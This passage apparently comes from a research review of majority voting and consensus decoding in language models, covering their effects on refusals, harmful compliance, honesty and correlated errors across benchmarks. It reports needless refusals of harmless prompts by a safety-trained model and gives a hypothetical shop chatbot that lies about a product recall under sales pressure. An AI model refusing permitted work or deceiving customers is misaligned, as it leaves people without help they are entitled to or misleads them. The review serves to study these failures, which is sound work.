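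More samples make the effect stronger. The table gives the chance that each rule returns a refusal when a model refuses a particular request 40% of the time and the similarities are the same as before.

| Rule | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on refuse or comply | 40% | 17% | 2% |
| MBR decoding | 40% | 62% | 99% |

MBR decoding is the better rule for dangerous requests, and the vote is better for harmless ones, but neither calculation includes information about whether a request is dangerous. Preference training can treat the two cases differently because annotators can prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous and a helpful answer when it is harmless.

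A vote on refusal also needs a way to sort free-text responses into the two groups. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a safeguard that labels each sampled response as safe or harmful and follows the majority label. Ties go to refusal or the most cautious response, and if the safeguard labels every response harmful, it returns a standard refusal. This takes three to five times as much computation as a single response. According to the paper, the safeguard fails when a weakness makes every response unsafe. The standard refusal can help in that case only if the labels are correct.

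A system with reliable safety labels has little reason to vote. If two of five responses are safe, it can return one of them, while a majority vote would return a harmful one. The labels also contain a judgement about which responses are acceptable, so even if this safeguard worked, it would not show that agreement alone is enough for safety.

### How similar real refusals are

Some models' refusals are even more uniform than those in the example. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a version that had extra safety training. Of 100,000 responses sampled from the original model, 99,699 were distinct, while a single response made up 99.66% of the safety-trained model's samples.

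That uniformity came with many needless refusals. The safety-trained model answered only 50% of 250 harmless prompts, compared with 84% for the original. It refused 112 of them outright, always with the sentence "Sorry, I can't do that." Identical refusals have a similarity of 1. If the other similarities were as in the example, MBR decoding would select such refusals whenever they made up more than about 27% of a large sample.

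Developers can train models to refuse in more varied ways. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced a stock refusal in training data with 15 phrasings, some formal and some sympathetic, and kept the explanation after each refusal the same. Models trained on the varied phrasings answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful than models trained on the stock refusal did, but fewer than models trained on the explanations alone.

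Varying the phrasing of refusals would probably also weaken their advantage under MBR decoding, because they would be less similar to one another. This would further reduce needless refusals, but it would also make a refusal less likely to be chosen when only a minority of samples refuse a dangerous request. A developer who changes only the style of a model's refusals could therefore change how often consensus decoding refuses, even if the model itself refuses as often as before.

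### How often refusals change between samples

Neither rule can improve on a single sample unless the model refuses in some samples and complies in others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen gave them 876 harmful requests with no adversarial wording and sampled 20 responses to each, five at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

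| Model | Responses that refuse (%) | Prompts with more than one label (%) | Prompts with under 80% agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5 | 18.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3 | 27.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 27.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3 | 26.3 | 12.0 |

On about three quarters of the prompts, all 20 responses had the same label, so a vote on the labels would have made no difference. Refusals were much more common than compliance. But these models had already been through safety training, so the results mainly show what consensus could add to it. There is less evidence about models without preference training. Ichihara and colleagues tested one such model for harmlessness and found that MBR decoding did somewhat better than a random sample.

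Some of the variation Larsen found comes from the labels. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts had more than one label. The share fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as full compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The judge also sometimes gave identical responses different labels. For Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, all five responses were identical on 154 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them.

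A vote would change fewer results than the table might suggest, since one differing response in 20 is enough for a prompt to count as variable. Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of five for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Voting over five responses at the higher temperature would therefore change the label on about one prompt in ten, and some of those changes would be from refusal to compliance.

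Among prompts that produce any full compliance, voting may fairly often make the harmful response more frequent. Larsen found at least one fully compliant response in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, and calculated how many samples it would take on average to get the first one. The median was two. If each figure is one divided by the compliance rate, the model complied fully at least half of the time in about half of the 454 cases. Voting would tend to make the harmful response more frequent in those cases and remove it from the rest, where it is less common.

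The result can also depend on how many labels the vote uses. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partially compliant responses and 8 fully compliant ones. With three labels, partial compliance wins. With two, "safe" wins 12 to 8 if partial compliance counts as safe, but "harmful" wins 17 to 3 if it counts as harmful. Someone therefore has to judge whether partial compliance is safe before counting the votes.

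Refusals varied most on topics where people disagree about what a model should refuse. Larsen sorted the prompts by topic using keywords and found less than 80% agreement on 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, but on none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clearer guidance on self-harm, while models are uncertain whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Voting would therefore most affect requests where the right answer depends on a developer's policy, which a majority of samples may not reflect.

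Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent and takes less compute than voting. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt five times, the responses received differing labels on 23.6% of prompts at temperature 1 and 5.1% at temperature 0. More consistent answers were not necessarily safer, though, since full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen thinks this may partly reflect less coherent responses. Larsen still recommends voting for high-stakes decisions.

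Voting helps most when a model usually refuses but occasionally gives a harmful response. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) found that sampling up to five responses per prompt from small models revealed harmful behaviour that a single response had missed, with most of the increase appearing by about the third sample. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also found that harmful responses that were rare in a single sample appeared far more often over 100 attempts. Both papers count a prompt as unsafe if any response is harmful, while a vote returns a harmful response only if enough of the others agree with it.

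When a model reasons before it answers, each sample needs its own chain of reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models on 1,946 prompts, including borderline ones chosen to produce a mix of refusals and compliance. They sampled five chains of reasoning for each prompt and five final responses from each chain. An automatic judge scored each response from 0 for refusal to 1 for full, specific compliance.

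The scores varied much less among responses that shared a chain than among all the responses to a prompt. For example, if every response from one chain scored 0 and every response from another scored 1, the standard deviation would be 0.5 across the two chains and zero within each. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. Drawing several final responses from one chain would therefore add almost no information about whether to refuse, so each response in the vote needs its own chain of reasoning.

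### Training a model towards its own majority

Training on consensus can change how a model responds to prompts where every sample is harmful, which a vote at decoding time can't do. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that trains a model on the prompts it receives in use. For each prompt, the system samples 64 responses and extracts a short label from each. Responses with the most common label earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The method doesn't need to be given correct answers, and in this experiment it had no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

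Khattar and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on competition maths problems mixed with harmful prompts from one of three sets, using six harmful prompts for every ten maths problems. After training, they tested each model on other prompts from the same set and used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to identify harmful responses. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses before and after training.

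| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whichever behaviour is already dominant. The 12 results that began below 50% fit this conclusion, since 11 fell and one stayed at 1%. The three that began above 50% fit it less well. The rate for Qwen 1.5B rose from 82% to 94%, as expected, but Llama 8B's barely moved from 90% and Qwen 0.5B's fell from 74% to zero.

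They attribute the stronger effect on refusals to the stock endings that refusals share. The system labeled each response by its last token. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, so their labels match, while harmful responses end differently and split their votes. For example, if 26% of the responses to a prompt are refusals with one ending and the harmful 74% are divided equally among three endings, each harmful ending has under 25% of the votes and the refusal wins. Matching endings have the same effect here as high similarity in the ten-sample example.

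Stock endings could explain the fall from 74% to zero, but they don't explain why rates of 82% and 90% didn't fall too. Refusals may be distributed across prompts differently in these cases, which the averages wouldn't show. If a model always refuses 10% of prompts and always complies with the rest, the samples for the rest contain no refusals for the vote to select. If it instead refuses 10% of the time on every prompt, refusals have some chance of winning.

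The extraction rule also affects which behaviour wins. In preliminary experiments, Khattar and colleagues used a rule that looked for a number and left the label blank if it found none. Harmful responses sometimes fell even further, though not consistently across models and prompt sets. This rule gives a refusal and a harmful response without a number the same label, so stock endings can't explain the drop. Harmful instructions may contain numbers more often, for example in numbered steps, and so match one another less. Either way, the reward comes from a formatting rule unrelated to harm.

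Because the test prompts were new, part of the improvement must also come from generalization across prompts. Consensus decoding treats each prompt separately, so it could not reproduce that part.

Adding harmful prompts also made the models worse at maths. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers before training, after training on maths alone, and after training on maths mixed with each harmful set.

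| Model | Before | Maths only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Llama 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Models trained on the mixtures all scored lower than those trained on maths alone, by 1.5 to 14 percentage points. Llama 3B ended below its original score with all three sets. After training on Llama Artifacts, Llama 8B answered no maths questions correctly, and 88% of its responses to that set's harmful prompts were still harmful.

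In the training logs, models reused the same phrases for many different maths problems. Llama 1B often wrote, "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0," even when that was wrong. A response that fits every prompt easily agrees with the other samples, so some of the fall in harmful responses could reflect a general loss of ability. In a test with Qwen 0.5B and JailbreakV-28k, giving no reward when the winning label was not a number removed both the safety gain and the maths loss, which suggests that the two had the same cause.

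Training on maths alone usually changed the rate of harmful responses by a few percentage points. The exception was Llama 3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%. When the training also included WildJailbreak prompts, the rate fell only to 16%. If rewarding the majority response to harmful prompts were the main influence, adding those prompts should have produced the larger fall.

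Harmless training prompts made the models less safe. Khattar and colleagues replaced the harmful prompts with 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and tested the models on JailbreakV-28k. The share of harmful responses rose from 27% to 38% for Qwen 0.5B and from 22% to 25% for Qwen 1.5B. For the Llama models, it rose from 9% to 22%, from 4% to 20% and from 1% to 3%, in order of size. The most common response to a harmless instruction is to follow it, and Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding this made the models more compliant in general.

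In these experiments, the same reward made a model safer or more dangerous depending on the training prompts. This matters for any developer who hopes to improve safety through agreement during ordinary use, when most requests are harmless. Preference training can include both harmful and harmless requests, with labels that favour refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest.

### Voting on multiple-choice safety questions

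Voting has produced more consistent gains on tests of what models know about safety. For *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn legal materials, mainly from mainland China and Hong Kong, into 24,860 multiple-choice questions on subjects including public safety, domestic violence and privacy. For each of 20 models, they sampled five answers per question and returned the most common one. Average accuracy rose for 18 of the models.

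Most of the gains were small. GPT-4o gained 0.8 percentage points, reaching 81.2%, and Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.4, reaching 76.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers varied least, and its score changed very little. Vicuna-7B, whose answers varied most, gained the most, including 6.3 points on questions about employment. Vicuna-13B was the only model whose average fell, by 0.6 points. It answered only about 30% of the questions correctly to begin with, so its most common answer was often wrong.

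At least one of Llama-3.1-70B's five answers was correct on 87.9% of the questions, about 11 points higher than the vote's accuracy. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which are common when there are only a few options.

SafeLawBench's multiple-choice questions test a model's knowledge of the law, not how it responds when someone asks for help breaking it. A model can know that secretly tracking a former partner is illegal and still explain how to do it. Refusing to answer also lowers a model's accuracy score, although Cao and colleagues acknowledge that refusal can be a sign of safety in some situations. Higher scores from voting therefore show that agreement can help a model apply what it knows, but they are weak evidence that it would refuse dangerous requests more often.

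The benefit was smaller for medical errors likely to cause harm. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if someone acted on them. For most of the eight models in the voting experiment, the researchers took the most common of 20 answers to each question.

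Without reference material, voting raised average accuracy from 79.3% to 80.0% and lowered the rate of high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. When the models had passages retrieved from a radiology website, voting lowered the high-risk error rate from 7.4% to 6.9%. The samples agreed too closely for voting to do much more. Without reference material, the samples strongly agreed on a high-risk wrong answer for 6.9% of questions, about three quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after voting.

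Repeated sampling left high-risk errors almost unchanged, but better information corrected most of them. Across 34 models, a short explanation written by a clinician cut the rate of these errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers and wrote the explanations to support them, so this is an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve in practice.

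## Honesty: whether errors cancel or repeat

Consensus decoding can make a model more accurate without making it more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the two separately. It records what a model says on a point where it might lie, and what it believes on that point. The model is honest if its statement matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the facts.

Suppose a shop's chatbot has information that the maker recalled a heater, but also has instructions to keep sales up. In 20 out of 20 samples, it tells a customer that there was no recall, so any vote returns the lie. A second chatbot that never received the information might give the same 20 answers by mistake, and a third might give them about a different heater and be right. Agreement between samples therefore doesn't show whether an answer is a lie, a mistake or the truth.

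*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the first case dishonesty and the second incompetence. It adds that honesty has no working definition when researchers can't tell what a model assesses as true.

Consistency can help establish what a model believes. *MASK* counts an answer as a belief only if the model gives it consistently, and then compares that belief with the model's answers elsewhere. Consensus decoding makes no such comparison. All its samples answer the same prompt, so any pressure to lie in that prompt affects all of them.

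Most research on voting and truthfulness measures only accuracy, but it is still relevant to one part of honesty: not overstating confidence. A system that presents unanimous answers as near certain is overconfident if those answers are often wrong.

### Voting on yes-or-no questions

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated sampling improves accuracy when no program can check the answer. The test used 335 questions with two possible answers: 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), 100 factual questions from BoolQ, 100 questions from Com2Sense about whether everyday scenarios made sense, and 100 questions asking for forecasts of events that happened after the models' training data ended.

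Five open models from three families answered each question 25 times at temperature 0.7 and 25 times at temperature 1.0. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled the five models' answers at the higher temperature, for 125 votes per question. They compared five ways of choosing the final answer:

- a majority vote
- the answer with the highest self-reported confidence
- a vote weighted by self-reported confidence
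- a vote weighted by how popular the model predicted its answer would be
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than the models predicted

No method consistently beat a single sample, and on the forecasts none did better than chance. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the sets at temperature 1.0.

| Model | BoolQ: one sample | BoolQ: majority | BoolQ: surprisingly popular | HLE: one sample | HLE: majority | HLE: surprisingly popular |
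|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |

On BoolQ, majority voting raised accuracy by 5.9 points for GPT-oss-20B and 2.2 for Qwen3-32B, and made almost no difference for the other three models. On HLE, it lowered accuracy for three of the five models. Because there were so few questions, the margins of error are roughly 8 to 10 points on BoolQ and up to 14 on HLE. The results are evidence against a large, dependable gain, but a small one remains possible.

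All the models did much worse than random guessing on HLE. HLE includes only questions that leading models had failed, so it probably makes shared misconceptions look more common than they are.

Taking more samples changed few answers. The most common answer at temperature 0.7 differed from the one at 1.0 in only 2.9% of cases. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether their own answers were right. Weighting votes by confidence or by predicted popularity therefore tended to favour answers that were already common.

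Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call two-option questions the most favourable setting for voting, while acknowledging that their results may not apply directly to open-ended text. The setting is unfavourable in one respect, because all wrong answers to a two-option question are the same. Errors can't scatter across different answers, so if a model usually gets a question wrong, the majority answer will be wrong too.

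The ICML 2026 paper *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* appears to be a later version of this study, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Jessica Chudnovsky, a co-author of the earlier paper, announced the ICML paper as her team's work, and its summary gives the same finding.

### Agreement on random strings

Models could agree on wrong answers because they learned the same misconceptions. To test for other causes, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues wrote 10,000 prompts that each contained 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, so shared knowledge could not produce agreement.

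Cohen's kappa, used here to measure agreement between pairs of models, is 0 when two models agree only as often as their overall preferences for each letter would produce by chance, and 1 when they always agree. Some pairs reached 0.35. If both models chose each letter equally often, they would agree 25% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 would mean they agreed 51% of the time. The pattern was similar at temperatures 0 and 1.

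The control shows that two models can agree even when there is no correct answer, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute to shared biases in how models process text. It doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions comes from these biases. Also, 0.35 is the highest value among the pairs, not the average.

### How many independent votes there are

The formula for overlapping judges in a reward model panel also gives the effective number of votes. To derive it, suppose that each of $n$ votes has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

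$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\,r\big)$$

The average of $m$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With a correlation of 0.35, 25 votes are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that above $1/0.35$, or about 2.9. This is only an illustration, because Denisov-Blanch and colleagues measured the 0.35 correlation between different models answering random strings, not between the errors of 25 samples from one model.

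It may seem odd that samples from one model have correlated errors at all, since the software draws each one independently. The correlation appears across questions, because some questions are harder for the model than others. If $p$ is the model's chance of being right on a question and $\bar{p}$ is its average over all questions, the correlation between two samples' errors is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

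In the earlier example, the model has a 90% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 40% chance on 40 others. The variance of $p$ is 0.06 and the average is 0.7, so $r$ is about 0.29 and 25 samples are worth about 3.2 independent votes. Raising the temperature can't remove this correlation unless it changes which questions are hard for the model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The correlation averaged 0.39 across pairs of models, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes.

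The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, since people also disagree about many of these items.

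The effective number of votes doesn't determine whether a panel beats its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 judges built from a smaller set of models and prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than any single judge. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single one by only 0.06 points.

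*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives one reason averages of this kind can mislead. An additional vote can change the result only when the others are almost evenly split, so its value depends on whether it is right in those cases. A judge whose errors usually match the panel's could still be useful if it is right when the panel splits three to two.

### Hard science questions

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each model answered each question at least 64 times, and Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample on the same question.

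Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. But average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. To see how both can happen, suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of three questions, all with a popular wrong answer, and a 50% chance on a fourth. Voting lowers accuracy to nearly zero on the first three and raises it to nearly 100% on the fourth, so average accuracy rises from 20% to about 25%.

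The headline percentages overstate the damage because they count any loss, however small, and because a single sample was unlikely to be right on many of these questions anyway. These losses still matter for honesty, because voting turns an occasional right answer into a consistent wrong one, which makes the system look more certain.

Bahuguna tried to identify the harmful cases by stopping after eight samples if at least six agreed, and voting over all 64 otherwise. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of voting over all 64 samples for every question. Even on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least.

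The model's confidence when it answered was no better as a guide. Bahuguna compared the probability of the chosen option's letter with that of the next most likely letter. When one of Qwen's samples gave a different answer from the majority, the typical odds in favour of its own letter were still hundreds of millions to one. By then, the chain of reasoning had already committed the model to an answer. Within a question, these odds did not distinguish right samples from wrong ones.

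### Fewer errors, but more uniform ones

Models that reason at length make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't explain the result. Models of two sizes answered each of 1,171 questions eight times in each mode.

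Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, the chance that two of the wrong ones coincide is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if four of six wrong samples give the same answer and the other two differ from it and from each other, $C$ is 0.4. Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons.

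| Questions | 8B model, reasoning off → on | 32B model, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

Reasoning still made errors more uniform when Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. This held in all nine comparisons with enough data. Althoubi restricted the questions because a reasoning model may get only the hardest ones wrong, and hard questions might have more tempting wrong answers, which could explain the uniformity.

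Overall, voting helped reasoning models at least as much as non-reasoning models, because reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples cut the error rate by about a quarter for both kinds of model. On the other sets, it cut the error rate by 16% for reasoning models and 9% for non-reasoning models.

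Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five sets of questions, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes disagreed in only 1.5% of cases.

### Panels on law and medicine

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. Each model answered each question once, at temperature 0 and without web access. The most common of the 15 answers was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

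Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or authoritative sources, not consensus, will make legal answers more reliable. The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average. Voting also doesn't require the labelled questions a developer would need to find out which model is best.

They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence of that, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

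On legal questions, a vote among several models can be more accurate than the best single one when a developer chooses the voters well. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports 91.9% accuracy for a vote among nine model-prompt pairs, against 84.9% for the best single pair. The researchers chose the nine that scored best on these same labelled questions after searching every possible combination, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

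In medicine, accuracy alone can hide the errors that matter most. Wind and colleagues call an error dangerous overconfidence when a radiologist had marked the wrong answer as high-risk or unsafe and the model gives it with at least 80% confidence. Their confidence score is based on agreement between samples, so it is 100% when every sample chooses the same option and falls as the samples spread across options.

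Without reference material, the 34 models in the main test averaged 94.9% confidence on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors, and 8.0% of answers were dangerously overconfident. A system that searched a radiology website in several steps raised accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but dangerous overconfidence stayed at 8.0% and confidence in high-risk errors rose to 93.0%.

Combining different models did not solve the problem. Wind and colleagues tested four panels of three models each. The panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 14.5% of the questions without reference material. In about half of those cases, all three models had chosen the same wrong option. On average, the panels were less accurate than their best members.

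### Why mixing model families helps only a little

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may barely reduce shared mistakes. Suppose two models judge the same false claims and wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of them. If $r$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

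If the models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. The formula also shows that a less similar partner may not help if it makes more errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on five datasets. They read each model's judgement from its text and from a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With one type of probe, choosing the second model from a different family lowered the correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When they used the models' text, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

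### Where wrong answers scatter

This is consistent with the large gains from voting in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of sampling there to programs that filter out wrong answers, but self-consistency improved PaLM's score on GSM8K without such a program. A better explanation is that the errors are scattered, so the wrong answers split the vote.

In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' maths data, the share of errors that repeat the same wrong answer varies widely. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems from MATH and 128 from AIME, a harder competition, and examined the problems where the most common answer was wrong. On those problems, a single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of the errors on MATH, depending on the model, and 20% to 63% on AIME. Voting had already failed on these problems, so their errors are probably more concentrated than usual.

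*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives a formula for predicting how well a vote between models will do on other reasoning problems. It uses the models' accuracy, the correlation between the models and the distribution of their wrong answers, and it needs labelled problems to supply these inputs. For a panel of four recent models, its predictions were off by an average of 3.6 points across six benchmarks.

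Even in maths, many wrong majority votes can't be corrected by counting the responses differently, because none of the responses is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 responses from each of three reasoning models on 150 competition problems. The vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases.

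Ma and Zhang then collected eight more attempts and replaced the original answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the same model produced the new attempts by more reasoning, they almost never changed the result. When the attempts were programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, requiring six of the eight to agree corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and did not turn any correct votes wrong. Adding a second model could improve on a weaker model's vote, but no pair was clearly better than its more accurate model alone.

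Many questions that matter for honesty have fewer possible wrong answers than a competition problem. Whether the maker recalled the heater has only one.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Disagreement between samples can reveal that a model is guessing, though agreement doesn't show that it is right. A system could respond to disagreement by withholding an answer or expressing doubt, which would make it more honest about its confidence. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* similarly suggests using the result of a poll to prompt the system to look up evidence, use a tool or ask a person.

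In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested which errors such a signal can detect. They collected wrong answers to science and trivia questions from four models and drew 15 more samples for each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested a standard detector that groups the samples by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error.

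The detector's score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The lower scores follow almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, since the detector measures spread between samples and these errors had none.

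More worryingly, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, while their varying errors fell sharply. Tan and colleagues found this in Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. This kind of check therefore misses a larger share of a bigger model's mistakes.

A second model can expose some self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This is much lower than the 87% in the Colombian law benchmark, but here the answers were free text instead of a choice of four options, and an error counted as shared only if the second model repeated it in every sample. Tan and colleagues used this difference between the models to build a better error detector from both models' activations, though they had to train it on answers labelled right or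 wrong.

Unanimous agreement between models is also some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with about 63% of the rest. Unanimity is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check first, but it is a poor basis for claiming certainty, since about one unanimous answer in 11 was wrong.

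Asking a model about both a claim and its opposite can reveal errors that repeating the same question can't. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so researchers can detect the error without knowing which claim is false. In the setting where up to 37% of jointly accepted claims were false, this check could prove that at least 11% were. It misses errors when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

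### Answers that are more popular than expected

The surprisingly popular method tries to recover the truth when most voters are wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say "yes" and expect 95% of others to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but also know that choosing Philadelphia is a common mistake, so they expect 80% to say "yes". The average prediction is then 92% for "yes", while the actual vote is 80%. The method returns "no" because it gets more of the vote than predicted, 20% rather than 8%.

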